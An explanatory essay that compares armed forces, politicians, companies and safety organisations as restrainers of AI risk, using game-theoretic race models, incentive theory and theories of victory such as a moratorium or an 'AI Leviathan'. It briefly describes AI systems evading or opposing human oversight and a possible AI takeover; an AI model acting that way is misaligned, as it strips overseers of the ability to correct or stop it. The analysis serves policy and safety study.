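# Whether military, political and economic interests can be trusted to restrain AI risk better than safety-focused research organisations

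## What is being compared, and what would it mean to trust an actor with AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm because people use them as weapons, because they fail in settings where failure is dangerous, or because nobody can control them any longer. Most of the worry is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can write, program and carry out many kinds of tasks, and about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Several groups can slow or speed up this work. Armed forces buy the systems, politicians can regulate them and investors fund their development. Since the early 2000s there have also been organisations whose stated purpose is to make AI safe.

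Some people think self-interest will restrain AI risk more reliably than good intentions. Generals want weapons that obey, politicians want to stay in office and companies want to keep their customers, so each has a reason to avoid a disaster. Others answer that the same interests also push these groups to move fast, and that only people who set out to reduce the danger will keep at it when it means losing money or power.

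Both camps hope for restraint. Here, that means an actor delays, limits or gives up an AI capability or use because it is dangerous, and loses something by doing so. A company that holds back a model because it does not work yet has given up nothing, so its delay is poor evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that works. Trusting an actor with a risk means relying on it to show restraint even when it has a lot to lose. That trust can be based on the actor's character, its interests, or other people's ability to detect when it fails to show restraint.

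### Which dangers

Four dangers recur in the dispute: loss of control, catastrophic misuse, accidents in military or critical systems, and concentration of power.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey by more than a hundred independent experts, Bengio and colleagues (2026) use the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, from evidence published before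 December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a further distinction from the report's previous edition. Active loss of control occurs when a system evades or opposes human oversight, while passive loss of control occurs when people hand important decisions to AI themselves, because competitors are doing so or because they have come to trust the results.

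Catastrophic misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

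Accidents can happen without malice or advanced machine intelligence. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A system authorised to retaliate by itself would have left no room for his judgement.

Concentration of power means that AI lets a company, a government or a small group dominate everyone else. This can happen even when every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Armies and companies are awkward choices to guard against this danger because they may gain from it.

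The actors rank these dangers differently, so saying that one of them "takes AI risk seriously" means little without specifying which risk. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its commanders in January's AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what a system does and what people want from it. But in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump also required the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A British minister told the UK Parliament that the government's AI institute works on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the China-based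 World Internet Conference, puts crime, false information and failures of critical systems first. It treats the triggers of a catastrophe as still poorly understood and leaves out military AI. Many campaigners worry most about extinction.

### Which actors

Armed forces and security agencies want AI to win conflicts and learn what rivals are doing. Politicians and regulators write and enforce the rules, and the politicians must also win elections. Companies and investors build, finance and sell AI for a return. Safety-mission developers are frontier developers whose founders made safe AI their stated purpose; OpenAI and Anthropic are the main examples. Independent safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research in the United States, study, test or campaign on AI risk and do not sell frontier models. The dispute is over whether armed forces, politicians and ordinary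 companies can be trusted to restrain AI risk better than safety-mission developers and independent safety organisations.

These categories overlap, because a safety-mission developer is also a company with bills to pay. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that said it had no need to generate a financial return. Little more than three years later, as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* recounts, it adopted a "capped-profit" form, which lets investors earn a limited return, so that it could spend more on computing power and staff.

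Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is both a safety research organisation and part of the government. The same minister said that it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security community. Funding also links safety and security organisations. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) cites a 2023 grant of $10.5 million for AI governance work from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety groups, to RAND, an American research organisation close to the security establishment. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the grant at his discretion, and for some months that year he was also a trustee of the body that helps to oversee Anthropic.

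### Races, and two games that describe them

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a model helps a terrorist start an epidemic, the developer bears very little of the harm. An AI race is a competition in which reaching a capability before rivals is worth more than reaching it later. Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer spends on making a system safe instead of making it more capable or finishing it earlier. Races and externalities both weaken the incentive to invest in safety, because each month of testing gives rivals a chance to get ahead and much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.

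Game theorists have built detailed models of such races, but two textbook games are enough to follow most of the argument. In each, developers A and B choose between holding back and racing. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result is listed first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race:

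| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A gets one more point by racing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A would race even if it believed a promise from B to hold back. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and a penalty of more than one point on racing would be enough.

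In the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. The name comes from a story about two hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability p. Holding back gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half. Here a credible promise from B, or an inspection that backs it up, can be enough to persuade A to hold back without any penalty for racing.

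The more A fears being left behind, the surer it must be that B will hold back before it does the same. If A's result from holding back alone were −7 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of B's restraint for holding back to be the better choice. That is roughly the position of the team that argued, in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk. People who believe this will race even in a stag hunt, unless they have very good evidence that the other side will hold back.

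The two games differ in the value of winning alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer does better than it would under mutual restraint, and in the stag hunt it does worse. A developer is closer to the stag hunt if it expects an unsafe system to harm its own maker, and in the prisoner's dilemma if it expects the harm to fall on others or does not expect any. Disagreement about whether AI companies or great powers can cooperate is therefore partly about how dangerous they believe the AI they are racing to build would be.

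### Four tests

Four questions can be put to every actor, whatever it calls itself.

An actor has more reason to reduce a risk if it bears the harm itself. An army whose drones fire on its own troops has an immediate reason to fix them, while a software firm whose product helps a fraudster has a weaker one. Extinction would kill the decision-makers along with everyone else, which gives them some reason to prevent it, but an executive who acts on self-interest alone will weigh only his own share of that loss against his own gain from going ahead.

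A trustworthy actor would have to understand the danger, and no actor fully does. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Regulators know less than developers, who supply much of their information. Just Security's essay cites David Collingridge's observation, made half a century ago, that a new technology is easy to control early, when its harms are unknown, but that control is slow and costly by the time the harms are plain.

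One test of an actor is whether it has the power to stop the risky activity. A developer can halt its own training run but not a rival's. A government can halt every company on its territory but has no such authority over foreign ones. An independent safety organisation can't halt anything itself and must persuade someone who can. A developer can also give up this power by contract. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, NSPM-11 requires contracts to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which the security agencies rely. A developer that sells to the American military on those terms can no longer shut off the system it sold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts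 or Congress should then decide which military uses are off limits.

Trust depends partly on whether outsiders can check what an actor does. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Governments are not obviously easier to check. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new policy brings testing in-house. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. In a stag hunt, checking both restrains the actor under inspection and gives its rivals the confidence to hold back.

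A World Internet Conference paper similarly proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control, access to information and ability to respond, with verification on top. It does not address who bears the harm. This omission is serious, because an actor can have all the control and information and still gain by going ahead. Just Security's essay, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, describes the general problem that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

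### The case for each answer

The case for military, political and economic interests is that they do not depend on anyone's virtue. A commander has no use for a weapon that ignores orders, and a company that loses its customers' trust loses revenue. States also have the power to enforce a decision, which no research institute has. Landau-Taylor argues that safety campaigners inspired the founding of the companies they now fear by spreading the belief that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is achievable and immensely powerful. They agree on no programme beyond delay, and in his view most of them cannot explain why a slower pace would produce more care. His argument weakens the case for safety organisations but does not strengthen the case for trusting the state, because he expects a government that believes the campaigners to develop AI for military purposes.

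The case for safety-focused organisations starts from externalities, the harms an actor causes but does not bear. Self-interest gives the actor no reason to prevent these, and the worst AI harms would fall mostly on people with no part in the decision. Somebody has to look for those harms before there is a commercial or military reason to do so. Unlike a buyer in a hurry, who asks only whether a system works, an organisation that exists for this purpose will at least ask whether to build it at all.

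Another possible answer is that neither side has earned trust and that the effort should go into making trust less necessary. Just Security's essay takes this view, arguing that industry self-restraint will not preserve prohibitions on weaponised or uncontainable AI. It calls for reliable enforcement and some global coordination, perhaps through an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But inspectors need a government's power behind them, and the governments with the most power over AI are themselves competing to develop it.

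## Who has a clear win condition, and does that make an actor more trustworthy?

One argument for relying on self-interest is that generals, politicians and executives have win conditions, whereas nobody can identify the point at which AI will have become safe. A win condition is an outcome that an actor can recognise as success, such as winning a war, winning an election or making a profit. The argument has no standard statement, so the version that follows is a reconstruction.

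An actor with a win condition is predictable. A legislature that knows a company wants profit can guess how it will react to a fine, and set the fine accordingly. Such an actor is also accountable, because its failures are visible. Governments dismiss generals who lose, voters remove politicians and shareholders replace chief executives. An actor with a win condition also knows when to stop, as an army can go home once it has won, whereas an organisation that exists to make AI safe can always find another danger, ask for more money and describe whatever happened as progress. If self-interest also gives actors with a win condition a reason to avoid a disaster, the public should leave the risk with people whose success it can check.

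The complaint about safety organisations has some merit, because a donor without an agreed measure of success can't easily tell a useful institute from a useless one. The rest of the argument assumes that armed forces, politicians and companies have clear win conditions for AI, and that having one makes an actor more likely to hold back something dangerous.

### Battles, elections and profits

An election is the clearest win condition, with a date, a count and a winner. But voters weigh everything they care about, so a politician can win by a wide margin without having done anything about AI. Profit is nearly as clear, at least in an established company. In a frontier developer, though, investors often invest for profits they expect years from now, so they may accept a large loss this year as part of the plan.

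It is usually clear who won a battle, but often not who won a war. In peacetime an army succeeds if nobody attacks, but it can't easily show that its weapons were the reason. A safety organisation is in much the same position, because it also succeeds when nothing happens.

None of these results shows when somebody has avoided a disaster. Suppose a careless AI policy carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one carries 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent under the careless policy and 99.5 per cent under the careful one. Voters or shareholders who judge by results will usually see no catastrophe under either policy, and the careless one will probably have cost less. This kind of accountability works badly for rare catastrophes, though it works for harms that are frequent or soon follow the decision, such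 as those from a faulty product.

### What does it mean to win the AI race?

The White House's *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and will win it. It also says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. But this defines winning as a ranking, which a rival can reverse the following year. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the contest that same week as one with "no clear prize or finish line".

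White House officials have suggested ways to measure a win. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, said America will have won if its companies hold, say, 80 per cent of the AI market in five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He applied the same figure to the world's computing power in remarks reported by MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also chose market share in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He proposed estimating it from the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, though this would be very hard to do for Chinese systems.

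These measures can conflict. If an American company sells chips to a Chinese developer, the American share of the world's computing power goes up, but the developer may use the chips to train models that take customers from American ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an objection of this sort at the event where Krishnan spoke. Krishnan answered that the sales deprive Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of revenue and slow them down. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the same sale was a victory, depending on whether they count chips or the users of models.

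The federal government has also reopened the question of what the race is about. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order gave his science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of the new term, which for now means the same as the old one. So when Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" in September, he was claiming only that it was ahead in AI. In his speech, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he promised to manage the technology's "bad elements" carefully, but also said that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it. Being in the lead had not made him more willing to slow down. China's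 president, Xi Jinping, had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which rejects American dominance but does not define success for China.

Analysts also disagree about the AI race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) reports that national security circles picture a sprint to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and proposes picturing a marathon to spread AI through the country instead. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five races with China and finds the American position precarious in all of them except the sprint. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn doubts that leading in AI is a sufficient goal. Better AI has to produce a specific advantage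 over a competitor, and someone then has to turn that advantage into a profit or a military victory while the competitor tries to prevent it. Lohn calls the plan for that last step a theory of victory. His list of such theories includes dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will, and cooperation, in which both sides gain. Dominance has been the main American approach.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a lasting victory would require the United States to use a temporary lead to disable China for good. It could do this by conquering the country, by destroying its capacity for AI research and keeping watch over it, or by threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise, Arbel and Tokson expect the follower to catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release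 alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, because they depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. They also consider AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a permanent one if the gains kept compounding. They doubt this will happen, because shortages of chips and electricity would limit the gains. If they are wrong, the race does have a clear win condition, and a government that believes this has a strong reason to rush to build self-improving AI, the kind of system people would find hardest to control.

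A lead could also make restraint possible. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build an advantage over China and then use it to put safety first. That plan needs a rule for when the advantage is big enough. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei on which capabilities America should lead, by how much and for how long. Without an answer, the leader can put off prioritising safety until the lead is a little bigger. Amodei runs a developer with a safety mission, so vagueness about winning is evidently not confined to governments.

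So the premise of a clear win condition holds for elections and quarterly profits but not for the AI race, where the yardsticks give a direction but no end point. This matters for safety because a race with no end can be used as an excuse indefinitely. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China is being used to justify discarding established methods of assessing risk.

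### What would count as victory for AI safety?

An essay by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, applies the idea of a theory of victory to AI governance. It defines victory as "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A theory of victory combines an end state of this kind with a strategy for reaching it. The strategy has to be plausible, which excludes persuading every developer to stop voluntarily, and it has to consist of actions people can take, which excludes relying on luck. The end state should leave humanity free to change course later.

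The essay suggests an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years as an example of what is secure enough. This is looser than it sounds, because if the risk is the same every year, an expected time of 1,000 years means a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within the first century. With 300 years, the chance is about 28 per cent. Nor could anyone confirm by observation that the world had met the standard, since a decade without catastrophe would be almost as likely at a yearly risk of 1 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet Convergence Analysis denies that the world is secure against nuclear war, because deterrence depends on leaders behaving rationally. People who work on safety can therefore define victory but may not be able to tell when they have achieved it, as a win condition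 requires.

The essay's first theory of victory, a moratorium, comes closest to meeting that requirement. It is an international agreement that indefinitely prevents AI development beyond some threshold. Convergence Analysis quotes a demanding version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development. In his version, governments would shut down the large computing clusters and cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, may use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Inspectors could count chips and find large clusters, so outsiders could tell fairly well whether a moratorium was in force. Humanity could also lift it later.

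Getting a moratorium is much harder. Every state would fear that a rival was cheating, and the agreement would need strong international institutions with control over computing power. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging. America alone had the bomb for four years after 1945, and the physicist Niels Bohr had already failed to win Churchill's support for heading off an arms race. Nuclear weapons were also easier to give up than AI, since they have only one use. Even a successful moratorium might need ever wider enforcement, because better algorithms would let people do more with smaller machines.

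Another theory of victory is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Several states could create it by agreement, or the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system could impose it. Soon after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell similarly suggested that America use its brief monopoly on the bomb to insist on disarmament elsewhere. Einstein replied that even a successful war for this purpose would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations. An imposed Leviathan closely resembles the only lasting victory that Arbel and Tokson could find in the AI race. Everyone would recognise it once it existed, but if its makers had got its goals wrong, it might be too late to correct them.

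Convergence Analysis's rule for choosing between these two is that a Leviathan isn't worth it if the first powerful system is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This can't be right as it stands, because it compares one option's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. If the chance of harmful goals is 40 per cent and the chance of a successful moratorium is 30 per cent, a Leviathan isn't worth it under this rule, even though its makers would have a 60 per cent chance of getting the goals right. If the failures are equally bad, one should compare the chances of success. But those are guesses too, and the people most likely to build a Leviathan have an interest in overestimating their chance of success.

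The last theory in the essay is defensive acceleration, associated with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Governments and technologists would speed up defensive uses of AI, such as cybersecurity and protection against epidemics, to keep them ahead of offensive ones. Convergence Analysis does not expect companies to do this for profit, so it wants governments to fund defensive work and prohibit some offensive work. It concedes that nobody can always tell in advance whether a technology will turn out to be defensive or offensive. Like the race against China, defensive acceleration has no clear win condition, because the defenders must keep their lead indefinitely.

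Convergence Analysis endorses none of the theories but asks people in the field to say which they favour. Their answers would help, because the theories can conflict. A campaigner for a moratorium and a developer hoping to build the first well-controlled system may both say they are working for existential security, though success for either could defeat the other's plan.

### Strong rewards for the task people can measure

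If generals, politicians and executives had perfectly clear win conditions, that could make them worse guardians, as a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggests. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. The worker has limited attention and will do a certain amount without a bonus. If the employer raises the reward for the task that is easy to measure, the worker spends more time on it, which can leave less for the others. When the tasks compete for attention, the best reward for the measurable one may be weak, and a fixed salary can be better than any bonus. The usual example is a school that pays teachers by test results and gets less of whatever the tests leave out.

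In a simple example with invented numbers, a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and safety, and its overseer can measure only speed. Without a bonus, the developer would spend 3 units on speed and 7 on safety. Let *s* be the effort it spends on speed and *b* the bonus it earns for each of those units. Moving away from its preferred split reduces its net benefit by (*s* − 3)²/2. It therefore chooses *s* to maximise *bs* − (*s* − 3)²/2, which gives *s* = 3 + *b*, up to the limit of 10. The public needs a product that is both finished and safe, so the product's value to the public is speed multiplied by safety, or *s*(10 − *s*).

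| Bonus per unit of speed | Effort on speed | Effort on safety | Value to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because this developer was too slow without one. The public loses once the bonus exceeds 2, and at 7 the developer does no safety work. But the overseer sees only the effort on speed, so every row looks like an improvement. The bonus stands for whatever victory brings, such as votes, profit or a promotion. A clearer win condition with a bigger prize therefore has the same effect as a larger bonus.

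The developer's behaviour is completely predictable, so predictability doesn't make an actor safe. Predictability is still useful to someone who can change the bonus. A legislature that understands a company's motives can tax the dangerous activity or make the company pay for harm, but it may not know how to influence a zealot. In a race between countries, however, the bonus is set by each side's fear of the other, not by an overseer. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has told his department that in military AI "speed wins".

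The example also overlooks the many cases where speed and safety don't compete. When a commander counts completed missions, making weapons more obedient raises the count, so a clear win condition works as its defenders claim. It fails for harms to outsiders and for dangers that appear only after the victory.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that it can be better to give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone else, with weak ones. Applied to AI, this suggests letting companies build the models and giving a separate body, whose staff earn the same whatever they decide, the power to stop a release. Having no election to win or profit to make is an advantage for such a body, but its staff's fixed pay would give them no reason to be diligent. They would need to care about reducing the danger for its own sake, so the arrangement still depends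 on the kind of motive that the win-condition argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Can safety have clear targets too?

The obvious reply is to measure safety as well. If the overseer in the example also pays *c* for each unit of safety, the developer chooses *s* = 3 + *b* − *c*. With a bonus of 6 for speed and 4 for safety, the developer returns to five units of each, and the public gets the full 25.

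Some sceptics of government within the AI safety field would welcome targets of this kind, because they think governments do well only when a clear and widely shared standard separates good results from bad ones. They consider government generally incompetent, but count DARPA, the American military's research agency, among the exceptions because it starts many projects and drops most of them. They think it could make progress on alignment if somebody gave it clear targets. But they doubt that such targets exist yet, and they expect that a law demanding a "comprehensive review" of each model would be just for show if nobody knew how to carry out the review. Their opponents answer that it is probably easier to judge whether a system is safe than to make one safe, and that regulators can err on the side of caution. Officials could enforce a crude ban on one type of system without understanding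 exactly what makes a system dangerous, though they would also stop some harmless ones.

Frontier developers have been publishing their own targets since 2023. Their safety policies typically name a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and commit the company to certain safeguards if tests show that a model has it. This gives outsiders a definite commitment to hold the company to. But the company usually sets the threshold itself and can change it, and a test result is only an indirect measure of the danger.

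A developer can meet a proxy for safety without reducing the danger. Suppose the developer in the last row of the table must score five points on a safety test before release. A unit of safety work earns one point, and a unit of coaching the model for the test earns two and a half. The developer can pass with five units of safety work, which leaves five for speed, or with two units of coaching, which leaves eight. With a bonus of 7 for speed, it will choose coaching. It then passes the test without doing any safety work and finishes sooner than an honest competitor.

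Even an honest developer can pass and be wrong, because Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Failing a test is more informative than passing one, since a model that gives a tester a working plan for a weapon clearly has that capability, while a model that doesn't may still have it. A threshold is therefore more useful for deciding when a developer should stop than for showing that a model is safe.

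## How does a race change what developers spend on safety, in theory?

A race discourages safety investment because rivals can get ahead while a developer tests its systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries can face this pressure too if they think others aren't taking comparable precautions. Game theorists have tried to work out how far this pressure lowers safety and when it stops doing so. Most of their models assume selfish players, so they show how much restraint self-interest alone can produce.

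### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most later ones cite. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a capability, *c*, which represents its skill and resources and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

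A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill can add up to μ points to a team's position in the race, while giving up all precautions adds one point. If μ is 10, skill can therefore matter up to ten times as much as cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, a team that gives up all its precautions overtakes any fully careful rival, however skilled.

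Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same problem and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own *s*. Consider a team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. A win is worth *s* on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ.
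- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The cost of the cut is therefore ε/*n*.

The two are equal when *s* = μ/(*ne*). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*). With μ and *e* both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent, while five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. Reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning as much against four rivals as against one, but a team with four rivals expects to win, and so to suffer from its own carelessness, only one time in five.

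Less enmity between teams greatly reduces the risk. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, and the risk in a five-team race falls to 60 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest that teams share technology, agree on common aims or merge.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In the second version of the race, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams therefore choose more safety than weak ones, which take risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. This risk-taking brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with each further cut in safety, which puts pressure on strong teams to cut safety too.

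In the third version, everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, so it doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses that level, again up to 1, which means that the top two teams take almost no precautions when they are evenly matched.

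The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. When skill matters a lot, private knowledge is usually less dangerous, because the winner is careless only if every team is weak, whereas with public knowledge the two best teams only have to be close in skill. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private, because the best of several teams is less likely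 to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was the realistic case, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now compare their models' test scores in public, which probably puts them closer to the third case. But the teams in the model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, and this assumption changes the effect of information.

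### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The teams in Armstrong's model always build something. Two developers or countries might instead both prefer to build nothing. Whether they can trust each other to do so depends on which of the two textbook games they are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted in August 2026, analyses this question for superintelligence.

If neither side builds, both get 0. The winner of a race gets *W*, and the loser loses the same amount. But there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both sides get *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

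A side that builds while the other pauses gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*| on average, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. If this is more than 0, building alone is better than a mutual pause and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than 0, the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes where (1 − *q*)*W* equals *q*|*D*|, which gives

*q* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The table shows A's average result on either side of it, with *W* equal to 1:

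| Chance of disaster | Both pause | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

At 5 per cent, A builds even if it is sure B will pause, because 0.5 is better than 0. At 20 per cent, A prefers to pause if B does. In both rows, A prefers to build if B builds, because the danger is the same whether A builds or pauses, and building gives A a chance to win.

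The essay treats nine as a conservative figure and considers 99 plausible, which would lower the threshold to 1 per cent. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible in principle. Some opponents of a pause have in mind a threshold of 50 per cent, which would be correct only if disaster were just as bad as winning is good.

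A risk above the threshold doesn't make a pause likely, though. The essay's payoffs imply that pausing is A's better choice only if A thinks the probability that B will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*q*|*D*|). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, A must be 81 per cent sure when the risk is 12 per cent, 44 per cent sure when it is 20 per cent, and only 11 per cent sure when it is 50 per cent. A treaty would therefore need excellent inspection when the risk is just above the threshold.

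The essay notes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but as in any stag hunt, the fear still raises how confident A must be that B will cooperate. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, A must be 71 per cent sure at a risk of 20 per cent, up from 44 per cent.

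The result depends heavily on the assumption that a mutual pause is worth 0. One reader objected that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing gives up a lot by waiting, perhaps his own life. The reader also suggested that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm of disaster, if victory meant using the universe's resources for one's own values. If *W* were twice |*D*|, the threshold would be 67 per cent. The author replied that government officials, at least, don't take life extension into account, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

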